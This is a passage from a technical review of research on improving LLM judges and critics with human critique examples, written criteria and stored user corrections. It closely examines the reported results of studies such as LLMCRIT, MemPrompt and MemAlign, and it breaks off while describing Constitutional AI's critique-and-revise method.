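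Popov and colleagues appear to have chosen the instructions, demonstrations and model on the same 600 translations, which would slightly inflate the judge's results. The judge also ranked translations less accurately than the linguist, putting 67.0% of pairs in the right order by MQM score, compared with 75.3% for the linguist. On this evidence, ORBIT-SC is about as good as a professional at finding where something is wrong, but worse at identifying exactly which words are wrong or which translation is better.

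### Other language pairs

Popov and colleagues tested whether the design worked for five other language pairs by using the English–Russian demonstrations to judge translations in those pairs. For two of the pairs, they also tried two demonstrations from the same pair. All the prompts had the brief instructions, and the figures are F1 scores.

| Language pair | Raters' scheme | No demonstrations | Matching language pair | English–Russian |
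|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | MQM | 38.9 | 39.1 | 39.2 |
| Chinese–English | MQM | 47.7 | 48.4 | 50.0 |
| Czech–German | ESA | 29.7 | – | 28.3 |
| English–Italian | ESA | 22.2 | – | 19.4 |
| English–Chinese | ESA | 20.4 | – | 18.3 |

Matching the languages did no better than using the consensus critiques. Popov and colleagues take this as a sign that how the linguists built the pool matters more than its language. That is plausible for Chinese–English, but the three English–German results are too close to show anything.

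They also say that their main findings transfer consistently, but this overstates how well the benefit of the demonstrations transferred. On the English–Russian test set, adding the two demonstrations to the brief instructions raised F1 by 9 to 12 points, depending on the model. In the other language pairs, the change ranged from a gain of 2.3 points to a loss of 2.8.

The judge's recall of major errors rose by 4.7 to 7.6 points across the five language pairs, but its precision fell in every pair. The demonstrations seem to have made it mark errors as densely as the Russian linguists had, regardless of the standard applied by the raters it was compared with. In English–Italian, it went from marking 3.6 errors for every one the rater marked to marking 5.2. Many of the extra marks may be real errors that a hurried rater missed.

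*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* similarly reports that demonstrations did not improve four other models' agreement with the raters, so its main results come from zero-shot prompts. Its tests also used MQM annotations from WMT23 and ESA annotations from WMT25.

Both findings may be explained by demonstrations helping mostly when the people who wrote them share a standard with the test set's raters, as Specialist's results with different raters also suggest. Professional linguists using RATE produced both the consensus pool and the English–Russian test set. The shared scheme can't be the whole reason, since the single experts also used RATE and their critiques barely changed F1. But the quality of the critiques and their fit with the test set improved together in this experiment. Separating their effects would require a test set marked by equally careful raters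 under a different scheme.

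## LLMCRIT: examples for each writing criterion

Popov and colleagues chose demonstrations that covered most kinds of translation error. *LLMCRIT* (Yuan, Liu and Gallé, 2024) applied a similar approach to written feedback, with a separate set of demonstrations for each group of writing criteria. A criterion is a rule that a text should meet, such as using Python's built-in exception classes to report bad arguments. The demonstrations don't have to resemble the new text, so the developer can reuse them for every text without measuring similarity.

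Yuan and colleagues present the method as a form of scalable oversight. They tested it on research paper introductions, Python code, and posts for a Reddit forum where people suggest story ideas. They also tested whether a critic needs demonstrations or whether a written list of criteria is enough.

### From guidelines to feedback

The method has four steps:

1. Collect guidelines for the task. For code, these came from Google's Python style guide, and for Reddit from the forum's rules and writing advice.
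2. Divide the guidelines into aspects, such as exception handling, and extract criteria for each. Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, did the extraction, and people removed duplicates.
3. Create demonstrations for each aspect.
4. Prompt the critic about the new text once per aspect, with that aspect's criteria and demonstrations, and collect the answers.

| Task | Aspects | Criteria | Demonstrations per aspect |
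|---|---|---|---|
| Paper introductions | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| Python code | 14 | 47 | 4 |
| Reddit posts | 6 | 25 | 4 |

In the third step, a random vector determines which criteria an example text violates. For an aspect with *N* criteria, the vector is

*s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ)

where 1 means that the text should meet the criterion and 0 means that it should violate it. With three criteria, (1, 0, 1) calls for a text that violates only the second. Claude 2 altered a human-written text to fit the vector, and a person corrected the result. Claude 2 then drafted feedback on the altered text, and a person fixed factual errors and improved the structure. Yuan and colleagues started from human-written texts because models that wrote flawed texts from scratch produced unnatural and simplistic errors.

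A model inserted the flaws on request and wrote the first draft of each critique, so these demonstrations are not purely human critiques of natural model errors. However, requesting flaws makes it easy to illustrate ones that are rare in natural outputs, as omissions were in the test set of Popov and colleagues.

Random vectors alone would not guarantee coverage. If each entry were a coin toss, the chance that none of *k* demonstrations violated a given criterion would be (1/2)^*k*, which is 1/4 for two demonstrations and 1/16 for four. The expected number of criteria without any example of a violation would be

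11 × 1/4 + 72 × 1/16 = 7.25

out of 83. The published prompts avoid this by leaving less to chance. The first demonstration for each aspect violates every criterion, and the second is meant to meet them all. Code and Reddit posts have a third that violates a random selection and a fourth that again meets them all. About half of the example texts are thus supposed to be good, and the feedback on them naturally contains praise.

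### Criteria against demonstrations

Yuan and colleagues tested seven models, all from 2023, on 100 texts per task. Each model gave feedback with neither criteria nor demonstrations, with criteria only, with demonstrations only, and with both. The table gives the number of criteria on which the feedback made a useful criticism or suggestion, added up over the 100 texts, so the maximum is 1,100 for introductions, 4,700 for code and 2,500 for Reddit posts.

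| Task and model | Neither | Criteria | Demonstrations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductions, Together 7B | 220 | 324 | 150 | 133 |
| Introductions, LongAlpaca 13B | 350 | 524 | 200 | 170 |
| Introductions, Command 52B | 349 | 435 | 117 | 130 |
| Introductions, GPT-4 | 542 | 983 | 666 | 656 |
| Code, CodeLlama 13B | 297 | 1,904 | 872 | 848 |
| Code, WizardCoder 13B | 389 | 1,095 | 547 | 583 |
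| Code, Claude 2 | 334 | 1,436 | 1,396 | 1,051 |
| Code, GPT-4 | 481 | 1,494 | 1,043 | 1,120 |
| Reddit, Together 7B | 152 | 200 | 241 | 245 |
| Reddit, LongAlpaca 13B | 165 | 557 | 258 | 268 |
| Reddit, Command 52B | 265 | 909 | 885 | 894 |
| Reddit, GPT-4 | 589 | 1,267 | 904 | 873 |

Criteria alone gave the highest count in 11 of the 12 rows. Demonstrations usually beat the empty prompt, but on introductions all three weaker models did worse with demonstrations than with the empty prompt. Adding demonstrations to the criteria generally made results worse. For GPT-4 on code, it reduced the number of helpful comments by a quarter. Yuan and colleagues conclude that giving a critic only the criteria is a reasonably good strategy in practice.

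The gains over the empty prompt are hard to interpret because the critic wrote only one piece of feedback per text in that condition. In the others, it wrote one per aspect, which meant 14 for each code file. Some of the gain probably comes from asking the critic for feedback more often and on narrower topics.

Comparing criteria with demonstrations is fairer, since the critic worked aspect by aspect with both. But the feedback was graded against those same criteria, which a critic given only demonstrations had to infer from the example feedback.

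Splitting the task further had mixed effects. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 commented critically on 69.5% of the criteria when given one at a time and 57.5% when given a whole aspect at once. But a smaller share of its critical comments were helpful when it reviewed one criterion at a time (83.8%, compared with 88.2%). This also takes about four times as many prompts.

### Feedback on the wrong text

Demonstrations did badly partly because the critic sometimes reviewed the example instead of the new text. For instance, if the example is an introduction about proteins and the new text is an introduction about translation, the critic might criticize the new text for not explaining how proteins fold.

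When prompts contained demonstrations, a smaller share of the models' feedback on introductions concerned the right text. The share fell from 80.0% to 37.6% for Together, from 96.0% to 59.6% for Command, and from 93.0% to 78.8% for LongAlpaca, but only from 100% to 94.2% for GPT-4. Yuan and colleagues describe these figures as shares of the valid feedback, but they are more likely shares of all feedback, since none is higher than the matching figure for validity.

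Length seems to be a large part of the problem. Reddit posts are short, and for every model at least 94% of the feedback given with demonstrations concerned the right post. Code files are longer, and WizardCoder's share fell from 99.0% to 54.5%. The prompt may also have caused some confusion, because it put the new text under the same "Example" label as the demonstrations. A clearer label would be easy to try. The problem is probably much rarer with today's models, given how little it affected GPT-4.

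It also can't explain the whole loss, because LongAlpaca's share of feedback on the right introduction fell by about 15% in relative terms, while its number of helpful comments fell by 43%.

### Milder feedback after praise

Demonstrations often made a critic less critical, even when it reviewed the right text. GPT-4's results on Reddit posts show this most clearly, because almost all of its feedback was about the right post under every condition. With the criteria alone, it made critical comments or suggestions, helpful or not, on 1,437 criteria. With demonstrations added, it did so on 1,110, or 23% fewer.

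Yuan and colleagues suggest that the critic picked up the positive tone of the example feedback. This fits how they built the examples. About half of the texts were meant to meet the guidelines, and for paper introductions they asked Claude 2 to comment on strengths as well as weaknesses. The opposite happened with AutoMQM, whose examples had to contain several errors and whose judges marked far too many words. Yuan and colleagues did not test examples without praise, so their explanation remains a guess.

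*LLMCRIT* also suggests that long demonstrations dilute the effect of the criteria. *TALEC* (2024) similarly reports that a judge applying an organisation's in-house criteria occasionally failed to recall their descriptions when the prompt contained too many examples. One remedy *TALEC* tested was to have the judge repeat the description before each verdict.

Milder feedback isn't necessarily worse. With the criteria, GPT-4 found something to criticise or improve in 1,025 of 1,100 possible cases on introductions, or 93%. Half of these introductions came from papers that a leading conference had accepted, and Claude 2 had added violations to only half of the full set, so some of the comments were probably unnecessary. The measure doesn't count correct reports that a text meets a criterion, and it excludes other comments only if they are vague, unusable or factually wrong. CodeLlama, a much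 smaller model, beat GPT-4 on code by 1,904 to 1,494, which also suggests that critics can score higher by commenting a lot.

### More even coverage, slightly more helpful comments

Demonstrations had two advantages over the empty prompt. First, they raised the share of critical comments that were helpful, by 2.7 percentage points on average and 13.7 at most. Based on the published counts, this average depends heavily on two results. On Reddit posts, the share rose from 65.5% to 79.1% for LongAlpaca and from 74.6% to 86.8% for Command. Across the other ten combinations of task and model, the share rose by about half a point on average and fell in five cases.

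The second advantage was that helpful comments were spread more evenly over the 47 code criteria. Without demonstrations, critics tended to miss some criteria entirely. The result is encouraging because a selection rule that gives every criterion its own examples should prevent this. However, the critic with demonstrations also reviewed the code one aspect at a time, which could have had the same effect. The published comparison leaves out the prompts with criteria alone, so it doesn't show whether demonstrations spread helpful comments more evenly than a written list of criteria would.

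### Grading by Claude 2

Claude 2 graded each piece of feedback on whether it was specific, whether it concerned the right text, whether it made a critical comment or suggestion about a given criterion, and whether that comment was helpful. To check the grades, two researchers labelled 300 samples for each of these four judgments. The table compares Claude 2's grades with the labels both researchers agreed on. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so the rarer answer counts as much as the more common one.

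| Decision | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific feedback | 96.5% | 83.4% |
| Right text | 94.2% | 70.2% |
| Critical comment or suggestion | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| Helpful | 88.5% | 77.3% |

Claude 2's 94.2% accuracy at judging whether feedback addressed the right text is weak evidence of its reliability, because the researchers answered "yes" for 93% of the samples and a grader that always said "yes" would have scored about as well. Claude 2 was much more reliable at recognising critical comments. The finding that demonstrations made GPT-4 less critical is therefore better supported than the exact rates of misdirected feedback, although grading errors are unlikely to explain a fall as large as Together's.

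Claude 2 also extracted the criteria, drafted the demonstrations, altered half of the test texts and was one of the critics for code. Because it altered the test texts in much the same way as the examples, critics with demonstrations may have had an advantage, but the written criteria still gave better results.

### Later tests of rubrics and examples

Two studies from 2026 used newer models to compare written criteria with examples of human feedback. For *SEFORA*, Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues (2026) collected 564 drafts of student essays with their instructors' comments. They had models comment on single paragraphs and compared the results with the instructor's comments. The essays aren't model outputs, but the study usefully complements LLMCRIT because the critiques are human and the flaws are natural.

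Its measure also penalises unnecessary comments. A program splits the feedback into separate points, scores each model point's similarity to each instructor point from 0 to 4, and pairs them one to one to maximise total similarity. If the instructor makes one point and the model makes two, one of which has a similarity of 3, precision is 3/8, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.50. If the model had made only the matching point, F1 would have been 0.75.

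The standard prompt contained the assignment and its grading rubric, as well as a list of feedback categories such as clarification and praise. It asked for one comment, on the most important issue in the paragraph. The other columns each change one thing:

| Model | Standard prompt | No rubric | No categories | Five examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.254 | 0.268 | 0.203 | 0.271 |
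| Mistral 7B | 0.277 | 0.278 | 0.251 | 0.258 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.312 | 0.285 | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.316 | 0.288 | 0.296 | 0.307 |

Across all matched prompts, five examples of instructors' feedback raised F1 by about 0.017. The examples made almost no difference on average when added to the standard prompt, and slightly lowered GPT-5.1's score. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues explain that examples help most when the instructions are weak. They call the rubric essentially neutral, although it added nearly 0.03 to the scores of the two larger models in this table.

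The number of comments mattered far more. GPT-5.1's F1 fell from 0.316 to 0.136 when it could make any number of comments. This strengthens the suspicion that written criteria did better on LLMCRIT's count partly because they made critics comment more.

Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, had a model infer written criteria from a reviewer's past comments. The model then predicted what the reviewer would say about a marked passage in a new text. In a competing method, the prompt contained the three past comments that a search judged most relevant. A model graded each prediction from 0 to 10 for how well it matched the real comment. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro preview, which also did the grading:

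| Information in the prompt | Research proposals | Essays | Seven constructed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No criteria or past comments | 3.00 | 7.98 | 2.16 |
| Three retrieved comments | 3.05 | 8.39 | 3.48 |
| Criteria, first version | 3.21 | 8.54 | 4.31 |
| Criteria after refinement | 3.42 | 8.71 | 4.60 |

Across all nine tasks, the refined criteria averaged 4.93, versus 3.97 for the retrieved comments. Most of that lead comes from the seven constructed tasks, where a model wrote the texts and derived the comments from an existing rubric. This setup favors a method that reconstructs rubrics. On the two tasks with naturally occurring comments, the leads were only 0.37 and 0.32, and the 0.37 lead is no larger than the variation between runs.

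The comparison also mixes criteria with examples, because each learned criterion includes sample passages with their comments. The full set of criteria draws on all the training comments, whereas the competing prompt had only three. The study gives clearer evidence against reusing an old critique. Using the most similar past comment as the prediction scored 1.58 on average, well below the 2.90 for a model given no past comments.

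### The cost of curated examples

Yuan and colleagues put the human work at about 8 minutes per demonstration, covering both the text and the feedback. They report 332 demonstrations, which gives about 44 hours. However, the numbers per aspect give a much smaller total:

(5 × 2) + (14 × 4) + (6 × 4) = 90

At 8 minutes each, 90 demonstrations would take 12 hours. The figure of 332 equals four demonstrations for each of the 83 criteria, but the method creates demonstrations for aspects, which contain about three criteria each. Counting each demonstration once for every criterion it covers gives 310, which still doesn't match.

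Checking the criteria for duplicates took about half an hour, but that doesn't include collecting the guidelines, which Yuan and colleagues describe as the step with the most manual work. They don't say how long it took. A developer also has to collect the guidelines before making this kind of demonstration, so the 12 or 44 hours are in addition to that work. Because the demonstrations added so little to the criteria, the extra hours are hard to justify on these results.

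An expert can also turn a single correction into a criterion. In *ValiAssist* (2026), an instructor edits one piece of model-written feedback on a student's program. GPT-4o compares the original and edited versions and proposes criteria, which the instructor can revise and apply to the feedback on all other submissions. One such criterion bans redundant encouragement at the end of the feedback.

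## Stores of user feedback: FBNet, MemPrompt and corrected judges

Some systems store every correction their users make, so the pool of critiques grows with use. The developer doesn't have to commission critiques in advance, but the users decide which outputs get one, and they can object only to faults they notice. Early systems used the stored feedback to improve a model's own answers, and more recent ones also use it to improve judges.

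### FBNet: repairing plans with earlier objections

In *Learning to Repair*, Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) studied a model that writes step-by-step plans for everyday goals. The model's plan for seeing an alligator at the zoo allowed the visitor to drive off before getting into the car. A user could object with a general rule, "Get in a car before driving". Their system, FBNet, would use the rule to fix this plan and store the rule for later plans.

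The store pairs each faulty plan, which is the retrieval key, with the user's feedback on it. A new plan goes through these steps:

1. An encoder compares the new plan with the stored ones, much as in nearest-neighbour retrieval.
2. If the closest stored plan passes a cosine threshold of 0.9, FBNet takes the feedback on it. Otherwise it continues without feedback.
3. A second model, the corrector, reads the new plan and the feedback and writes an edit, such as adding a step or changing the order.
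4. A program applies the edit.
5. If the user objects to the result, the objection goes into the store.

The corrector receives the old feedback but not the old plan, so FBNet doesn't use demonstrations in the strict sense. It also depends on a trained corrector, which Tandon and colleagues fine-tuned on 843 plans for which crowdworkers had supplied feedback and edits. They asked the workers how they would explain the mistake to a five-year-old, in order to get feedback that would apply to more than one plan.

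The main test had 545 plans. For a test of reuse, the researchers took 72 of these and altered them so that the original feedback still applied. Some alterations only swapped a word, such as "carton" for "box", but about 80% were analogies, such as opening an oven door instead of lifting blinds. The figures show how often the corrector produced exactly the expected edit:

| Feedback given to the corrector | Main test | Altered plans |
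|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Retrieved from the store | – | 16.7% |
| The right feedback, supplied directly | 38% | 22.2% |
| Irrelevant feedback from a similarly worded plan | 3% | – |

Tandon and colleagues summarise the gains as up to 30 points for repairing errors and up to 7 for avoiding similar ones. The exact-match gains are somewhat higher, at 34.5 and 9.8 points. But the 9.8-point gain reflects a rise from only 5 correct edits to 12, on a test where every altered plan had a very similar plan whose feedback would also fit. Ordinary users may not supply such pairs.

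The last row shows the result when retrieval returns misleading feedback. Tandon and colleagues conclude that no feedback is better than misleading feedback, but the half-point difference is only about three plans. It is safer to conclude that feedback from a similar-looking plan can be useless.

Exact match is a strict measure. It counts "choosing a book" as wrong if the expected step was "picking a book". In a sample of 50 failures, about half of the edits were acceptable, so the true success rate with the right feedback would be near 70%. The comparison between rows is more reliable than the percentages.

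### MemPrompt: feedback on the reading of a question

*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) dropped the corrector and put stored feedback directly into the prompt of GPT-3, a 2020 model. Suppose a user asks, "What word is similar to good?" and GPT-3 answers "wood", which sounds similar. The user explains that "similar to" means "with similar meaning". The system stores the question as the key and the explanation as the value. When someone later asks for a word similar to "surprised", the system finds the earlier question and attaches its explanation to the new one.

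As in FBNet, a similarity threshold keeps feedback out of the prompt if no stored question is close enough to the new one. The prompt also contains a few fixed worked examples, some of which show GPT-3 how to use this kind of explanation. The retrieved feedback therefore clarifies the new question rather than serving as a demonstration.

People often ask questions they can't answer themselves, so they can't judge whether the model's answer is right. Madaan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 state its understanding of each question along with its answer, as in "The homophone of good is: wood." The word "homophone" is enough to reveal the misunderstanding, so the user in this example can object without knowing a synonym for "good".

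This helps only if the model's stated understanding of the task predicts whether its answer is correct. Madaan and colleagues found that GPT-3 rarely misstated the task but answered correctly, or stated it correctly but answered wrongly. In the word puzzles, the understanding and the answer were almost always right or wrong together. In questions about whether an action was ethical, the correlation between the two was only 0.36, so checking the model's understanding was a much less reliable way to check its verdict.

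The experiments simulated users with a program. When GPT-3 got a question wrong, the program supplied the correct feedback from the dataset with a set probability, because real users don't always respond. One comparison method filled every prompt with as much recent feedback as would fit, whether or not it was relevant. The table gives accuracy in percent, which for the word tasks is the share of questions that GPT-3 understood as intended.

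| Task | No stored feedback | Recent feedback | Retrieved feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word relations | 37 | 80 | 98 |
| Unscrambling words | 77 | 91 | 90 |
| Ethics, feedback as a category | 48.3 | – | 60.0 |
| Ethics, feedback as free text | 34.4 | – | 45.2 |

Retrieval was clearly better than filling the prompt with recent feedback on word relations, but not on scrambled words. Filling the prompt cost about three times as much. The word-relation questions used many phrasings to ask for five things, such as a synonym or an opposite, so a small number of stored explanations could correct most of the mistakes. Most judges face a larger set of possible misunderstandings.

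In the ethics tasks, the feedback may also have revealed part of the answer. The categories included "cheating", "betrayal" and "harm", and a model told that a question is about betrayal can often predict the verdict. The gains may therefore overstate what a user could achieve by correcting only the model's understanding.

Madaan and colleagues also combined the stored feedback with worked examples chosen by nearest-neighbour retrieval. They report a consistent 10% improvement from using both, which suggests that clarifying a question and showing examples of similar questions can help in different ways.

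### Finding feedback for the same kind of mistake

Two cases can need the same feedback even when they look very different. One of the ethics questions was about filling in a false time sheet at work, and another was about telling one's parents that one is studying while at a party. Both are about lying to authority, but an encoder that compares wording is unlikely to match them.

For the free-text ethics task, Madaan and colleagues therefore had a separate model guess what feedback a user would give on the new question. The system then searched the stored feedback for the closest match to that guess. A judge that uses its own draft to search for human critiques would do much the same.

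Accuracy was 34.4% without stored feedback, 38.5% when the search matched questions directly, and 45.2% when it used the guessed feedback, so guessing more than doubled the gain. This is encouraging for critiques because it shows that searching by the likely objection can work where searching by the input does poorly. However, guessing which moral rule applies is probably easier than guessing which word in a translation is wrong.

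Bad retrieval still accounted for about a third of the wrong readings in a sample that Madaan and colleagues examined. In one case, a person had looked up a former girlfriend on Instagram and was pleased to find her less pretty than before. The system retrieved feedback about looking at someone's social media, which is labeled as fine in the dataset, when the relevant issue was judging people by their looks.

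*Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) describes a recent system that uses no encoder. The model turns feedback into guidelines and saves them in files with descriptive names. Before a new task, it lists the files and reads those whose names seem relevant. For a film review, it might open a file whose name mentions a critique rubric for "chaos cinema". In one example, the model found and applied the right guidelines, and its score rose from 0 to 9.2 out of 10 after the first round of feedback. A single successful case is little evidence of how often the file names mislead the model.

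### Judges that learn from corrections

LangChain's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples* describes how LangSmith, a product for testing applications built on language models, stores corrections to a judge's scores. A user who disagrees with a score can change it and add an explanation. LangSmith saves the correction in a dataset with the relevant input and output, then includes examples from that dataset in later prompts to the judge, five by default. If the dataset contains more than the chosen number, LangSmith selects at random.

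A correction with an explanation is a full demonstration because it gives the judge both a score and the reasons for it. If the user changes only the number, the judge just gets another scored example, and AutoMQM's experiments showed that a judge can easily copy a score.

The closest recent successor to MemPrompt is a judge called MemAlign. *MemAlign*, a post by the research team at the software company Databricks, describes the judge's two stores of expert feedback. One contains general rules that a model extracts from the feedback, such as preferring a company's certified data tables to its raw ones. The other contains individual cases, especially ones the judge got wrong. Every prompt includes all the rules but only the most relevant cases, five in the main tests. MLflow's *Judge Alignment* lists MemAlign as the open-source toolkit's default way to align a judge with human feedback.

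Databricks compared MemAlign with prompt optimisers, programs that search for better prompts by testing them on labelled cases. In these tests, GPT-4.1-mini learned from up to 50 examples per dataset, on tasks such as checking answers for correctness and safety. On new cases, MemAlign was better than the optimisers at judging correctness and about level on the other kinds of judgement. Adapting the judge with MemAlign took about 40 seconds and cost $0.03, compared with 9 to 85 minutes and $1 to $5 for the optimisers.

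The judge often reached more than 90% on the examples it had learned from, while the optimisers often levelled off between 70% and 90%. This is useful if the same cases come up again, but it is weak evidence of better judgement, since the retrieved cases may include the one under review, along with its correction. The results on new cases are more informative, though they also come from the company that makes the product.

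Databricks also compared written feedback with plain labels on one dataset, where the judge had to assess the use of technical terms. Feedback had a slight advantage with five or fewer examples, and the gap narrowed with more examples. An early advantage makes sense because an explanation can state a rule that a judge would otherwise have to infer from several labels. But the data came from Feedback-Collection, a public dataset in which GPT-4 wrote the responses and the feedback. The result is therefore weak evidence about human critiques, which are often shorter and less consistent.

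*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) uses a similar design for a judge of compliance with Chinese content rules. A DeepSeek model reads each wrong verdict together with a human expert's feedback, then writes one general rule and one example for later use. The system adds the rule to its store only after checking it for conflicts with existing rules. The example contains a summary of the question, the correct verdict and the reason, but it has no field for the response that the judge assessed. The judge therefore gets the expert's reason without the words it was based on, which would be a serious loss for a critique that depends on exact wording.

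A pool of only corrections can also make errors look more common than they are. Suppose a judge approves 100 outputs and a user finds 10 of them faulty. The pool then contains 10 critiques of faulty outputs and nothing about the 90 good ones. Earlier experiments suggest that judges can pick up such patterns from their prompts, so this judge might start to reject too many outputs. Adding a few verdicts that the user agreed with would be a simple precaution, though none of these sources reports a test of it.

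### How many corrections a judge needs

Willison (2024) quotes the researcher Shreya Shankar, who said that people in her user studies expected a model to "get it" after one or two demonstrations. Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* recommends at least 10 reviewed cases for reasonable results and 50 to 100 for better ones. In the MemAlign tests, the judge visibly improved with 2 to 10 examples, although when choosing between two answers it sometimes got worse before it recovered.

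Users may also change their minds as they go. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners using EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks of a model's outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks for each, as short programs or prompts for a judge. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the candidates that agree best with those marks. The marks help choose the judge but are not included in its prompt as examples.

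The task was to extract the names of well-known people and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some went back to revise earlier grades. While grading, one participant found rules that were not in the original prompt. Another said the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs first. When asked on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the finished checks matched their grades, participants answered from 1 to 6, with a median of 4.

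Criteria drift is a problem for any store of corrections, because an early critique may reflect a standard that its author has since abandoned. Two demonstrations by the same person can then contradict each other. MemAlign lets users delete or overwrite old records, which helps if they remember what they wrote. The compliance judge's conflict check compares new rules with old ones, so an outdated example could remain in the store.

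More grades don't necessarily solve the problem either. In a separate test, Shankar and colleagues gave EvalGen 16 graded outputs for each of two applications and chose the criteria themselves. For product descriptions, the resulting checks caught 73% of the bad outputs but also rejected 39% of the good ones. For information taken from doctors' calls, they caught only 33% of the bad outputs and rejected 10% of the good ones. An automatic method that used all the grades, but had no human help with the criteria, did no better on the calls and caught only 49% of the bad product descriptions. Choosing sensible criteria seems to have helped more than the additional grades.

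A large store can even be a disadvantage. Databricks warns in a post on agents' memory that agents can learn the wrong lessons from low-quality records and that retrieval gets harder as a store grows.

### Choosing which outputs to ask about

A developer can get more from a limited number of corrections by choosing which outputs people see. EvalGen estimates how likely each ungraded output is to be bad, based on the checks it has passed or failed, and uses these estimates to choose which output to show next. It updates the estimates after every new grade.

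*ScatterShot* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) helps people choose ordinary worked examples. It is based on the premise that people tend to supply examples of the most obvious patterns and cannot tell when they have enough. The system groups unlabelled inputs by pattern, then asks the user about groups that have few examples or that the model still handles badly. In simulations of two text-rewriting tasks, the resulting prompts performed 4 to 5 percentage points better than prompts built from randomly sampled examples.

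The same approach could fill gaps in a pool of critiques. If users keep correcting wrong dates in translations because these are easy to spot, a system could ask them about idioms or omissions instead. But the system would have to group outputs by likely flaw, and a model that could do this reliably would already be a fairly good judge.

### What a scored example does on its own

An example can improve a judge without teaching it about the flaws in an output. After seeing one answer with a score of 6, a judge may simply use the scale more consistently. Lail and Markham (2026) call this effect anchoring and provide a useful control for it in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*.

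They used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a test set for judges. Each question has four answers, one of which is correct. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and succeeded if the correct answer got the highest score outright. In some runs, the prompt also included another question with an answer and its score as a reference example. A model produced that score, so the example involved no human critique.

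The reference answer could be a correct one, an incorrect one or one of each. As a further control, some examples came from a different category, such as a safety question for a judge of mathematics. The researchers tested each prompt with a single judgement per answer and with the average of eight. The figures are percentages of questions judged correctly:

| Reference example | One judgement | Average of eight |
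|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 81.5 |
| Correct answer | 72.4 | 81.0 |
| Incorrect answer | 73.8 | 81.7 |
| One of each | 72.8 | 81.5 |
| Different category | 72.4 | 81.7 |

With one judgement, a reference example added roughly 1 to 2 points. An example from another category helped as much as a correct answer from the same category, so the judge probably benefited from seeing how the scale was used rather than from the content. The gains are also small compared with the margin of error, about 2 points either way for the judge without an example.

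Averaging eight judgements removed the benefit. Lail and Markham say that all the variants were then within 0.2 points of the judge without an example, although the one with a correct answer was 0.5 points lower. They attribute this to averaging already reducing the random variation in the scores, so that an anchor adds little. Averaging also reduced ties from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. Because a tie for first place counted as a failure, anything that spread the scores out could raise accuracy without making the judge better at recognising a good answer.

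A one-sentence criterion for each category still helped, adding 3.0 points with one judgement and 2.1 with eight. With eight judgements, the criterion alone gave 83.6%, slightly more than the 82.6% for the criterion plus a reference example. Similarly, written criteria in *LLMCRIT* usually did better without demonstrations.

The experiment contained no human critiques, so it does not show that they are useless. Specialist's gains of 17 points over shuffled demonstrations are far too large for anchoring to explain. But a developer has more reason to be sceptical if five corrected examples improve a judge by a point or two. A fair test would compare the corrected examples with examples that have scores but no explanations, averaging several judgements for both.

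### Many examples or a trained prompt

As a store grows, a developer could put much more of it into the prompt. *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (Song, Zheng and Luo, 2024) tested judges with far more examples than usual. They report that GPT-4o judged better with many examples than with few or none, and better still when the examples included written reasons for the verdicts. A model had written those reasons, so the result is stronger evidence for explanations in general than for human critiques. MemAlign doesn't show whether adding many human critiques to the prompt helps, because its prompts contained only five retrieved cases however many it had stored.

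A developer with thousands of human ratings can instead train a soft prompt, a short sequence of learned embeddings placed before the ordinary text, without changing the model's own weights. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained soft prompts for four open models that judged an online shop's chatbot. The training data was 9,615 chatbot responses that three people had each rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Each judge learned to predict the average rating, so it did not learn one rater's habits or the reasons behind a score.

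Adding a trained soft prompt to a short rubric improved agreement with the human ratings for every model and every quality. It also did better than the raters' full guidelines, though these were a strong alternative in some cases. The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. On toxicity, replacing the short rubric with the full guidelines raised alpha from −0.398 to 0.757 for Qwen 3.5 9B, without any training.

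Janusko and colleagues did not test a prompt with a few rated examples, so the study can't show whether a soft prompt is better than few-shot prompting. That comparison matters because some of the judges' mistakes looked easy to correct. With the short rubric, Llama 3.1 8B apparently applied the toxicity scale partly backwards, and reversing its scores raised agreement from −0.539 to 0.391. Two examples in the prompt, a clearly toxic response scored 1 and a polite response scored 5, might have had much the same effect with far fewer than 9,615 rated responses.

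## Critique examples in scalable oversight

User corrections are less dependable when the output is a long program or a research plan, where people easily miss mistakes. In scalable oversight, which deals with such tasks, demonstrations with critiques have three uses:

- A developer can prompt a critic to point out possible flaws to a person who is evaluating an output.
- A developer can prompt a judge to score a model's outputs during training, so that the model learns to write what the judge scores highly.
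- A developer can prompt a model to critique and revise its own outputs, and then train a model on the revisions.

A critic's mistakes are easiest to catch when a person reads its critiques and can reject false alarms. In training, a judge may produce many thousands of scores that nobody reviews.

### Critiques and revisions in Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used critique examples to produce training data. They wanted to make a chatbot less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. Their method started with a model that had learned to be helpful but not to avoid harm:

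1. Give the model a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. Ask it to critique its answer according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
3. Ask it to rewrite the answer in light of the critique.
4. Critique and rewrite the new answer, up to four times in all.
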